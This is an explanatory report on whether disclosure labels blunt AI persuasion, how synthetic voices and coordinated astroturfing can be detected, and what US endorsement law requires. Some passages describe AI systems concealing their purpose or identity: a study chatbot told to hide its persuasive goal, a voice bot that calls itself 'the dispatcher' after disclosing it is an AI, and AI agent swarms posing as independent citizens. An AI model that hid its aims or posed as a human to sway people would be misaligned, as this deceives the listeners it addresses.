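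The figures in the table are changes from before to after the conversations. The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, so part of each rise may have nothing to do with persuasion, but this does not affect the differences between the groups. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the results may not apply to subjects on which people have made up their minds.

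### What people already know

Almost everyone in the unlabelled group had worked out that their partner was an AI, so a label would have given them no new information. 29.5% of them remembered seeing a label, although none had been shown.

The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, offers an explanation for this. Over a lifetime, people learn how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they use that knowledge to look for the tactic, question the claims and think of objections. On this account, a disclosure reduces persuasion if it helps people recognise an attempt they would otherwise have missed, and does little if the attempt was already obvious. Participants' own reports fit the model. Their awareness of being persuaded was 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale with the purpose disclosure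 than with the AI label alone, which did not raise it.

Participants in every group were dealing with outreach from a campaign and could have guessed that it wanted something. The purpose card was much blunter, and it also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which sounds like a confession. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure of the purpose, the method and the concealment together, and they note that they cannot separate the effects of the three. A campaign that never told its voice agent to hide anything would have no such order to reveal, so a plain "This call asks you to oppose the bottle bill" might reduce the effect by less than half.

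Other evidence suggests that people respond to information about a speaker's motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that models that seemed politically biased were less persuasive. Like the purpose card, a warning about bias gives the listener a reason to doubt the argument, whereas knowing that software produced it may not.

### When readers think a person wrote it

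An invented voice can pass as human, so the chatbot result might not carry over to audio. A better comparison would be an experiment in which many people don't realise AI is involved.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author. Only 31% of the unlabelled group believed that an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had and the others were unsure, so the label would have told most of them something they didn't already believe.

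The AI label made no detectable difference to how much the messages persuaded people. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the gap between the AI-labelled and unlabelled groups was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. People who thought they were reading a human expert moved about one point more than those who thought they were reading an AI, which could easily be chance. Older participants, however, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

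So giving people a new fact in a disclosure isn't enough to change how they respond. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, because knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't tell a reader why anyone sent it. But the labels described both the AI and human authors as experts, which may have made the AI more impressive than an ordinary disclaimer would. The messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion. Gallegos and colleagues expect a larger penalty for AI messages that are personal and sound human, and the retired bus driver's testimonial is that kind of message.

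Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and they designed the chat so that a human expert would seem plausible. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, whichever description people had received. Of those told they had an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell.

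A likely reason is that the facts accounted for most of the persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger falls in conspiracy belief to factual argument, and not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Good evidence is just as good when it comes from a machine, but a shopkeeper's worries about storage count for much less if the shopkeeper doesn't exist.

However, a newer experiment with nearly the same design had a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) asked people who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine to debate a conspiracy theory about the disease with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the openly identified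 AI to do better because people might find it more neutral, but participants rated it as less neutral.

The exclusions make this gap hard to trust fully. Ballot and colleagues dropped 87 people from the human group because they doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180, but kept sceptical people in the AI group. If the 87 had not changed their minds, including them would have reduced the human advantage from about 6 points to less than 2. That is a harsh assumption, and the true gap is probably between those two figures. The researchers suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, or that attitudes towards chatbots have become more negative since the earlier experiment.

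Some other evidence for a penalty comes from people's ratings. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label credited them to AI instead of a human. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of a news article about a proposed policy in a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, but the label's wider effects were limited. Ratings are a weak guide to persuasion because a reader can rate an article lower and still end up agreeing with it.

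### Why did disclosure ruin a sales call?

The largest effect on record comes from telephone sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. They were customers of a financial services company, according to the publisher's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (INFORMS, 2019). When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start of the call that the caller was a chatbot, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

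Luo and colleagues report that disclosure made calls much shorter and that some customers hung up early. The drop in sales persisted after the researchers accounted for hang-ups and for people who never responded, so hang-ups can't explain all of it. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

Hang-ups limit what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment can show about real calls. Their participants had to complete two rounds of conversation to finish a paid survey, and of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card, only 15 quit before the chat began. A voter who answers the phone has no such reason to stay. If a label cut the share of voters who stayed on the line from 5 percent to 4 percent, the campaign would lose a fifth of its average effect, even if the label changed nobody's response to the arguments.

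A second field experiment gives some idea of how large that loss might be. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025), a Chinese trucking platform's voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers to offer them loads. In some calls, it began by introducing itself as the platform's AI customer service. According to the paper's online appendix, this lowered the share of drivers who responded by 11 percentage points, from roughly 85 percent. It had no detectable effect on call length or on the share of drivers interested in taking the load. The drivers who didn't respond because of the disclosure may mostly have been those who would have turned the load down anyway.

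The truckers' calls were commercial too, so the commercial setting can't fully explain the collapse in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The listeners also had different things at stake. A driver who said yes was only agreeing to discuss the price with a person later, while the financial customer was making a purchase and had to rely on what the caller had told them. Voters on a persuasion call risk no money, which puts them closer to the truckers. Donating or signing a petition may be more like making a purchase. Since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions, a label could leave opinions unchanged and still reduce the number of signatures a campaign collects.

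The date of a study probably matters as well. Luo and colleagues published before ChatGPT existed, when customers had good reason to doubt that a chatbot knew much about finance. They found a weaker reaction among customers with more experience of AI, but people who already use AI may differ from others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that familiarity removes the penalty. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots, and still found a penalty in 2026. High stakes and low expectations of the technology both seem to have contributed to the penalty, and customers hanging up seems to have added to it.

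The trucking experiment also suggests that humanlike speech can soften the effect of disclosure. When the chatbot identified itself as an AI but said "um", "uh" and small exclamations, drivers responded about as often as they did to the plain, undisclosed voice, and their interest in taking the load was 15 points higher. In the sample call, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI and then, in its next turn, called itself "the dispatcher". A sponsor could likewise comply with an AI-origin rule but have the voice act so human that listeners overlook the disclosure.

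### Who pays for honesty?

Experiments with political advertisements have mostly found that an AI disclaimer hurts the advertiser. In 2024, Scott Babwah Brennen's centre at New York University tested disclaimers with wording from Michigan and Florida law on about 1,000 people. Engadget reported that viewers reacted badly to the disclaimers, and that in attack ads the candidate behind the ad suffered more than the target (*Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*). Brennen told Marketplace that "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI" (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024).

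The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, one with no AI and one in which AI generated the candidate's voice and facial expressions from the same script. Viewers recorded their reactions from moment to moment. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that when the AI disclaimer appeared, approval dropped sharply and viewers paid closer attention. The disclaimer also made people more mistrustful of the version that contained no AI.

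Consultants have an interest in finding that disclaimers do harm, and the report in Campaigns & Elections gives no sample size. Still, the result for the AI-free ad is a useful warning. The disclaimer read that the ad "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", so a viewer can't tell whether the producer tidied up a background or fabricated a speech.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw a purpose disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. The AI label alone had no such effect. But in the same researchers' other 2026 experiment, people who only read about AI outreach thought worse of the organisation behind it, perhaps because people are more likely to judge the practice when they read a description of it than when they have a fluent and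 useful conversation.

A campaign that discloses its use of AI voices therefore loses trust, while one that conceals it loses none until someone catches it. When the chance of getting caught is small, disclosure rules can reward dishonesty. The drinks group could leave its forty recordings unlabelled, while a rival group that uses AI to read its real members' words aloud adds a disclaimer and loses trust.

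Labels may also make unlabelled content seem more genuine. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when fact-checking warnings appeared on some false headlines, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Listeners who get used to AI labels could likewise assume that any voice without one is human. The experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't detect this effect, because each participant saw only one message or held one conversation. The danger is plausible in American politics, where most of the AI ads found during the 2026 midterms carried no disclaimer.

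Habituation would work in the other direction, because people would stop noticing a label they see everywhere. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr name it as a risk for purpose disclosure but did not test it. In the consultants' experiment, viewers more familiar with technology were less likely to lose trust when they saw the disclaimer. That result fits with habituation, but it fits equally well with these viewers understanding how little the disclaimer told them. Testing habituation properly would require showing the same people labels for weeks.

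### Spoken disclosures and invented voices

A listener can miss a spoken disclosure more easily than a reader can miss a banner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the card on screen for at least ten seconds and the banner in view throughout the chat, yet only 79% of the purpose group later remembered the purpose disclosure. In the consultants' test, many viewers didn't notice a disclaimer in small type. A radio spot has no banner, so someone who tunes in halfway through misses a disclosure made at the start. A podcast clip can lose its disclosure if someone cuts that part out before sharing it.

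Some rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the purpose disclosure reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who registered it. If the same were true of speech, and only 40% of the audience heard a disclosure at the start, the average reduction would be:

0.4 × 8.6 ≈ 3.4 points

That is half of what they found on screen. Repeating the disclosure would reach more people, but their full purpose card is about 200 words long and would take more than a minute to read aloud. Their banner, stating that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", would fit easily into a call or a radio ad. Nobody has tested whether a sentence that short works on its own.

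The timing of the disclosure also matters for people who hear the whole message. In the sales experiment, Luo and colleagues disclosed the chatbot to customers at the start, after the conversation or after a purchase, and found that late disclosure reduced the penalty. A rule that requires disclosure without specifying when would let a sponsor put it at the end, after the listener has heard the argument.

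The effect of an AI-origin disclosure on an invented supporter is harder to predict. The listener probably believes the bus driver is real, so the disclosure would be new information, as it was for many of Gallegos and colleagues' readers. His testimony also depends on his being a real pensioner with real bills, while their policy messages did not depend on the author being real. That is a reason to expect a larger effect than they found. But a listener can still assume that a real driver wrote the words, and the label does not reveal that the other recordings have the same author.

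No published experiment appears to have tested how disclosure affects listeners who take invented voices for independent supporters. The trucking and sales experiments used spoken calls, but each caller spoke openly for a company. Researchers could play people several synthetic testimonials for the same cause and randomly assign them to be told nothing, that the voices were AI-generated, who paid for the recordings, what the recordings were meant to achieve, or that one sponsor had invented all the speakers. They would also vary whether the disclosure came at the beginning, at the end or in every recording, and have some listeners start partway through. Besides measuring opinions, they would ask listeners how many separate people they thought supported the cause. A telephone version would let people hang up.

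## Can synthetic voices and manufactured support be detected?

Listeners often mistake synthetic voices for human ones. Detection software does far better in laboratory tests, though it can fail on clips from social media or phone calls. Neither listeners nor software can tell from the sound of a set of recordings whether one sponsor organised them.

### What listeners can hear

In an early test reported in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 people tried to recognise synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Those who judged one clip at a time recognised 73% of the synthetic clips and 68% of the real ones. Others, who heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence, picked out the synthetic one 86% of the time. Audiences rarely have a genuine version for comparison, and none exists for an invented voice. The researchers used only one woman's voice in each language and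 synthesis software from 2021, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs' software to clone the voices of 220 Americans and asked 300 listeners whether each clip was real. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested three groups of listeners. One group heard 40 real speakers mixed with clones of them, a second heard the same speakers mixed with 40 invented voices, and a third heard all 120 voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clones to adults under 31, who could hear each clip only once.

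| Study | Synthetic voices | Listeners | Synthetic clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones of 220 people | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones of 40 people | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Ivory and colleagues | The same clones | 172 | 51% | 56% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 40 invented voices | 50 | 59% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones and invented voices together | 50 | 30% of clones, 61% of invented voices | 72% |

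Guessing would score 50%, so listeners could barely tell these 40 clones from real people. They did better with invented voices but still took about two in five for human. Before they learned that any voices were synthetic, they rated the invented ones slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 58 against 54 on a 100-point scale. The listeners took these tests in October 2024, and newer software may well produce more convincing voices.

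Invented voices fooled more people in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a small test in which two stock commercial AI voices and two men read the openings of scam calls, including scripted hesitations. The 22 listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With so few listeners and voices, the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that "um" and "uh" are poor evidence of a human speaker. The men may simply have read the hesitations less naturally than the software did.

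In the largest test, an online game described in Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people tried to tell real speech from the output of 138 synthesis systems. They recognised 71% of the synthetic clips, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64% of the real ones, down from 73%. Clips from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and players recognised 61% of them. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech. That is plausible, but the newer game used different real recordings, some of which may sound odder. The results do not separate cloned from invented voices.

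Training doesn't help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 Mandarin speakers listened to labelled human and AI voices for 12 minutes. Their brain responses to the two kinds of speech began to differ, but they barely got better at telling them apart. Listeners can't rely on their confidence either. In Ivory and colleagues' test, they were, if anything, slightly worse than chance at knowing which of their answers were right.

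All these participants knew that some of the voices were fake. Radio listeners get no such warning, and Ivory and colleagues expect people to catch fewer fakes when nothing has made them suspicious.

### How detection software works

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes a detector as having two parts. A feature extractor turns the sound into numbers, such as the energy at each frequency from moment to moment. A classifier then compares those numbers with patterns learned from recordings labeled real or synthetic, and gives the clip a score. Whoever runs the detector chooses how high a clip must score to be flagged.

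The patterns are mostly tiny flaws that synthesis software leaves in the sound wave. A detector doesn't need a real person for comparison, so it can check the invented bus driver as easily as a cloned senator. But the flaws vary by software, so a detector can miss speech from a generator that is new to it. King considers this one of the field's fundamental problems. Another is that every detector wrongly flags some genuine speech.

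Researchers usually measure detectors by their equal error rate. They adjust the detector's threshold until the percentage of real clips it wrongly flags equals the percentage of synthetic clips it misses, and that percentage is the score. Random guessing scores 50%.

The best published error rates for detecting synthetic voices are now very low. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that combines 14 sets of test recordings. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.5% across all of them, with three commercial systems at 1.6% to 2.3%. Many older open-source detectors have error rates between 16% and 46%.

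Results on social media clips have been much worse. In *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected real and fake clips of 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages, and ran eleven academic detectors on them. The equal error rates were between 40% and 50%, close to guessing. One detector had an error rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory test, 7% on an older set of English YouTube clips and 49% on the new collection. Retraining that design on more varied recordings reduced its error rate on the new clips to 28% at best, which is still about 19 times the lowest rate on the leaderboard. Commercial detectors may do better. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, notes that in a separate test on audio that circulated in 2024, the best of eight commercial systems classified 89% of the clips correctly.

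Compression can make synthetic voices harder to detect. Platforms shrink audio files by discarding details that people barely notice but that a detector may depend on. Telephones remove even more. A traditional phone line carries frequencies from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, while young people can hear up to about 20,000, so flaws outside the line's range are lost. The line also adds distortions to both real and synthetic voices.

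*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested detectors under seven transmission conditions. A detector that used a full set of acoustic measurements became unstable on narrowband telephone audio. One that used only four measurements of the voice's lowest resonance performed almost the same under every condition, but it was not accurate enough to use on its own. An expert could explain its results to a court, though.

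Developers can prepare a detector for poor sound by training it on damaged copies of recordings. Teffic-Audio's developers added background noise, telephone filtering, several kinds of compression and the short gaps that occur in internet calls. The error rate was 1.5% with this training and 5.9% with only a simpler kind of added distortion. But the system had also trained on material from some of the collections used to test it, so it would probably do worse on voices from a new generator.

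Synthetic voices are even harder to detect on live calls, because the detector has to produce a result during the conversation. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection tools work after the fact, and that software monitoring every call would create a privacy problem.

### Why most flagged clips could be real

Suppose a podcast platform scans 100,000 clips, 1% of which are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones.

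Synthetic clips flagged: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

Real clips flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

Share of flagged clips that are synthetic: 950 ÷ (950 + 4,950) ≈ 16%

If 1% of the clips on a platform are synthetic and a detector is right about 95% of each kind of clip, about five out of six flagged clips will come from real people. Real clips are so much more common that the ones it wrongly flags outnumber the synthetic ones it catches. Even with error rates of 1.5%, matching the best leaderboard score, only about 40% of flagged clips would be synthetic. If the platform instead relied on people who judged as well as Lavan and colleagues' listeners did with invented voices, only about 3% of flagged clips would be synthetic.

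Benchmarks can hide this problem. In the test sets that *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* describes, synthetic clips are at least as common as real ones and sometimes outnumber them by about 12 to 1. At the 12-to-1 ratio, more than 99% of the clips that the podcast platform's detector flagged would be synthetic.

Some real recordings are probably more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Teffic-Audio's developers cite evidence that noise, the recording environment or the way a person talks can lead detectors to mistake real speech for synthetic. A volunteer who records a message on an old phone in a noisy kitchen may be at greater risk than a professional actor in a studio.

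As synthetic speech becomes more common, a flagged clip is more likely to be synthetic. If 20% of the clips were synthetic, about 83% of the flagged clips would be. But many of those would be harmless, such as episodes of the thousands of AI-hosted shows that Inception Point AI openly produces. The platform still could not tell from the flags which voices belonged to an astroturf campaign.

### Watermarks and signed files

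A provider can make its synthetic audio easier to identify by adding a watermark, a pattern in the sound that is too faint for people to notice but that matching software can find. A positive result is strong evidence that a particular provider's system generated at least part of the recording. A negative result proves very little, because the speech may have come from a system that adds no watermark, or the watermark may have become too weak to read. Bhatti and colleagues note that watermarking generally depends on the makers of speech software building it in.

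Signed provenance data is a record attached to a file that can state which program created the file, when, and what edits followed. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. The program that creates the file signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed the audio or the record since, but not that the speaker is telling the truth or that a shopkeeper named in the recording exists.

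A telephone call carries the sound but not the file, so the person who answers never receives the signed record. Someone who records a radio spot on a phone also creates a new file without the original's history. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the sound, but room echo, background noise and the telephone's narrow frequency range can weaken it. Whether it survives depends on its design and on how bad the sound is. Even if it does, a person on a live call who has no software to read it needs a spoken disclosure.

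California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to mark AI content. As enacted in 2024, it applied to companies whose publicly available generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. They had to embed hidden data in the images, video and audio their systems produced, recording the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique code. They also had to give the public a free tool for reading the data and let users add a visible or audible disclosure. A 2025 amendment postponed the start to August 2026 and required large online platforms, from January 2027, to check for provenance data and show it to their users.

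SB 1000 amended the Act again in 2026 and took effect when the governor signed it. It removes the million-user threshold and shifts the emphasis from disclosures that people can perceive to embedded ones, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). Removing the threshold matters for voices because a sponsor could easily use a small speech company that would have been exempt. The shift to embedded disclosures makes the law less useful to radio listeners, since these disclosures reach only people who have the file and think to check it. The European Union has its own marking requirements.

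If the drinks group's agency used a covered provider, all forty recordings should contain embedded data. A journalist who checked them could learn that the shopkeeper, the nurse and the bus driver were synthetic, and perhaps that they came from the same system, but thousands of unrelated customers may use that system. The provider's own records could show that one customer had ordered all forty voices. However, the Act's 2024 version barred the public tool from revealing personal data, and the required data did not include a sponsor's name.

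### Finding one sponsor behind many speakers

To find astroturfing, investigators have to look at how the speakers behave as a group, because a test for synthetic speech can't show whether their support was manufactured. Forty actors reading the drinks group's scripts would pass any such test, while forty people who have lost their voices to illness and speak through software would fail it, even if each had reached an opinion alone.

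A common method is to count how often each pair of accounts posts the same message at nearly the same time. One match could easily be chance, but if two accounts match repeatedly, the investigator links them. A dense cluster of links suggests that someone is directing the accounts.

Franziska Keller, David Schoch, Sebastian Stier and JungHwan Yang tested this approach in 2020 on a campaign whose participants were already known. South Korea's National Intelligence Service had run Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens during the 2012 presidential election, and court proceedings later made a list of them public. Traces of coordination distinguished these accounts from regular users better than the features of single accounts that bot detectors usually examine. The researchers also used these traces to identify further accounts that had probably taken part. The campaign seems to have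 had only a limited impact on political discussion on Twitter.

Two years later, the same four researchers, with Schoch as lead author, applied the method to every campaign in Twitter's published database of astroturfing accounts. On average, 74% of the accounts in a campaign had posted or retweeted the same content as another account in the campaign at about the same time. This behaviour was negligible among the ordinary users they chose for comparison. The pattern held across countries and years, but the database contains only campaigns that Twitter had already caught, so it may be missing those that coordinated less obviously.

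The researchers attribute the pattern to staff incentives. Employers can't easily check how much effort staff put into posing as citizens, so staff have reason to copy a colleague's message, which is quicker than writing a new one.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) lists the signs that used to expose manufactured campaigns: duplicated wording, sudden bursts of posts, accounts with little history, and little real interaction with other users. AI most directly weakens the first sign, because a language model can word each message differently. Since the drinks group's forty scripts share hardly any wording, transcribing the recordings and searching for repeated sentences would probably find nothing.

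A 2026 *Science* article by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describes how AI swarms could take manufactured support further. A swarm is a group of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt to responses. The article recommends that platforms continuously monitor for statistically unlikely coordination instead of judging posts one at a time. It offers a forecast and proposals, and does not measure how well such monitoring would detect a swarm.

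Running the campaign leaves other signals. Somebody has to open the accounts, schedule the uploads, and pay the agency, the speech company and perhaps the platform. If thirty accounts date from the same week, share a payment card and have never discussed anything except bottle deposits, that is strong evidence of coordination, even if their scripts differ. The scripts may also share arguments, since they all come from one brief. Software can compare the meaning of the recordings and find, for instance, that they all cite the same obscure cost estimate. That is weaker evidence, because real people could have read the estimate in the same newspaper.

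No single organisation holds all of this evidence. The speech company knows who ordered the voices and the agency has the contract, but the platform has neither piece of information. In a telephone campaign, the phone company can see that one customer placed 100,000 calls, while each voter knows about only one. Outside researchers see little of this unless companies share it, and Kunst and colleagues want the law to require platforms to give researchers access. Investigators with legal powers can demand more, as New York's attorney general did when tracing the source of fake comments sent to a federal regulator.

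### Real volunteers coordinate too

Suppose a recycling charity that supports the bottle bill emails 200 members a list of facts one evening and asks them to record a message before the next day's hearing. Some are shy and have AI software read their words. The recordings appear within hours of each other and make the same points, and some use synthetic voices, but they all express the sincere opinions of real people. Alloing and colleagues note that grassroots movements also coordinate, although research suggests that they spread information in a less orchestrated way than astroturf campaigns do.

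People who post at similar times can easily look coordinated when they are not. Suppose two unconnected people each post once a day, at random times. The chance that they post within ten minutes of each other on any day is about 1.4%, and the chance that they do so five days running is about one in two billion. If both instead post at random times during the hour after the evening news, the daily chance rises to about 31%, and the chance of five matches in a row to about one in 375. Among 1,000 such people there are 499,500 possible pairs, so about 1,300 pairs would match on all five days without any coordination.

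Investigators have to compare suspicious accounts with people who follow the same events, rather than with the general public. Schoch and colleagues used several comparison groups, but a method with a low error rate among ordinary Twitter users may still have a high one among members of a well-organised union or church.

Even a correct finding of coordination doesn't prove deception. Kunst and colleagues describe apps that send supporters AI-written messages to post from their own accounts. One such product, LogiVote, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The account holders are real people who may agree with every word, but they misleadingly appear to be acting independently. Kunst and colleagues consider whether the practice turns citizens into mouthpieces for a hidden organiser or gives ordinary people some of the organising power that wealthy interests already have.

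Meta, which owns Facebook, has tried to target deception by acting against groups that work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. According to research cited by Kunst and colleagues, Meta has since narrowed its focus to hostile "threat actors". That protects ordinary campaigners from mistaken removal, but it might also allow a domestic trade group that invents its supporters to escape removal.

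A platform could use signs of coordination as a reason to ask questions, and remove accounts only if the answers are unsatisfactory. The charity could explain its email and its members could confirm that they exist, but the drinks group could not produce the retired bus driver. The questions would also burden some honest people, because a real driver who criticises a local employer may have good reason not to give his name.

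## What must advertisers disclose under US endorsement law?

US law forbids companies from inventing satisfied customers to promote their products, and disclosing that the voice is AI-generated does not by itself make such a testimonial lawful. The main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it act against unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC considers an ad deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their decisions. If an ad targets a particular group, such as older people, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

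The FTC applies this power to testimonials through its Endorsement Guides and its Consumer Review Rule. The Guides explain how the agency interprets section 5, but they are not binding law, so it must still show that an advertiser broke section 5 itself. The Rule, in force since October 2024, is binding, and a company that breaks it can face civil penalties.

### An endorser who only appears to exist

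Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a promotional message is an endorsement if consumers are likely to think it reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. A message read from a script can therefore be an endorsement.

The endorser can be a person, a group or an institution, or can merely "appear to be" one. The FTC added that phrase in 2023 and explained in its notice adopting the change that it covers writers of fake reviews, organisations that do not exist, and virtual influencers, which are computer-made characters that promote products on social media. An invented voice that claims to have used a product therefore counts as an endorser.

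Many invented voices do not count as endorsers. Examples include an announcer who praises a painkiller on the drug company's behalf without mentioning personal experience, and two shoppers who discuss laundry detergent in an obviously fictional supermarket scene. But if an ad uses actors as diners and seems to record their opinions of a breakfast cereal with a hidden camera, viewers may well think they are real customers, so the advertiser should clearly disclose that they are actors.

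Fictional scenes are harder to recognise in audio than on television. A television viewer can see the lighting, the camera angles and the staged set. When two synthetic voices chat on a podcast, with pauses and interruptions, listeners have fewer signs that the conversation is scripted. The more natural it sounds, the weaker the advertiser's argument that everyone would recognise it as fiction.

An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and anyone presented as a user of the product must really have used it. An invented customer can't meet either condition. However, the Guides let advertisers use stand-ins for "actual consumers" if they clearly disclose that the people in the ad are not consumers of the product. In one FTC example, older actors in a television ad play users of an app that supposedly halts cognitive decline. The ad discloses in both sound and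 picture that they are actors, and the FTC would judge how clear that disclosure is from an older viewer's perspective.

### When must an advertiser disclose a connection?

Advertisers must disclose a material connection if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. A material connection is a tie between endorser and seller that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement, such as a payment, a free product, a job or a family relationship.

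The same payment can therefore need a disclosure in one setting and not in another. A podcast host who reads an obvious commercial need not mention the payment, because listeners expect it. When a tennis player praises an eye clinic during a talk-show interview, viewers may not guess that the clinic is paying her. She must disclose the payment during the interview, because a line in the closing credits is too easy to miss.

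If an advertiser makes a claim aloud, the disclosure should also be made aloud, at a volume and speed that ordinary people can follow. A note in a podcast's episode description would not be enough for a spoken testimonial.

The FTC's treatment of sham reviewers fits invented speakers better than its treatment of paid endorsers, because nobody can pay an invented speaker. In one FTC example, a trampoline manufacturer deceives consumers by running a review site that appears to belong to an independent institute. The Consumer Review Rule also bans companies from passing off organisations they control as independent reviewers. A supplement maker would probably break that ban if it secretly ran a podcast on which invented hosts compared supplements. Labelling the hosts as AI would not help, because listeners still wouldn't know who controlled the show.

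An advertiser can be liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not, which matters when the endorser doesn't exist. Advertising agencies and public relations firms can also be liable for endorsements that they know or should know are deceptive. The FTC declined to extend this liability to firms that only provide production services, with no role in the content and no direct knowledge of whether it is accurate. A speech company that sells voices from a catalogue seems to fit that description, though the FTC was not discussing AI when it made this exception.

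### Binding rules against fake testimonials

The Consumer Review Rule, which the FTC attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025), forbids a business from writing, creating or selling a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person giving it exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A business also may not spread such a testimonial about its own products if it "knew or should have known" that it was false.

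An agency that writes a testimonial for an invented customer falls under the first ban, which has no "should have known" condition. The FTC (2024) confirmed in its explanation of the Rule that advertising agencies count as businesses because they sell services. The company that commissioned the ad falls under the second ban. A podcast that carries another company's ad is probably outside both bans, because it did not create the testimonial and the product is not its own.

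To win civil penalties under the FTC Act, the FTC must also show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by a rule, or that the circumstances fairly imply this knowledge. A company that approved a script for two customers it knew were imaginary would find it hard to deny knowing this. It would have a stronger defense if its agency had given it convincing but false customer records.

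Some commenters on the draft Rule objected that section 5 already made fake reviews illegal. The FTC replied that the Rule would make enforcement faster and penalties more likely. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had ended the agency's practice of using one part of the FTC Act to recover consumers' money directly. The remaining route generally required two separate proceedings, but the FTC can seek the money for violations of the Rule in one.

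The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a company released forty invented product testimonials and a court counted each recording as one violation, the maximum would be:

40 × $53,088 = $2,123,520

A court could count violations differently, and it need not impose the maximum.

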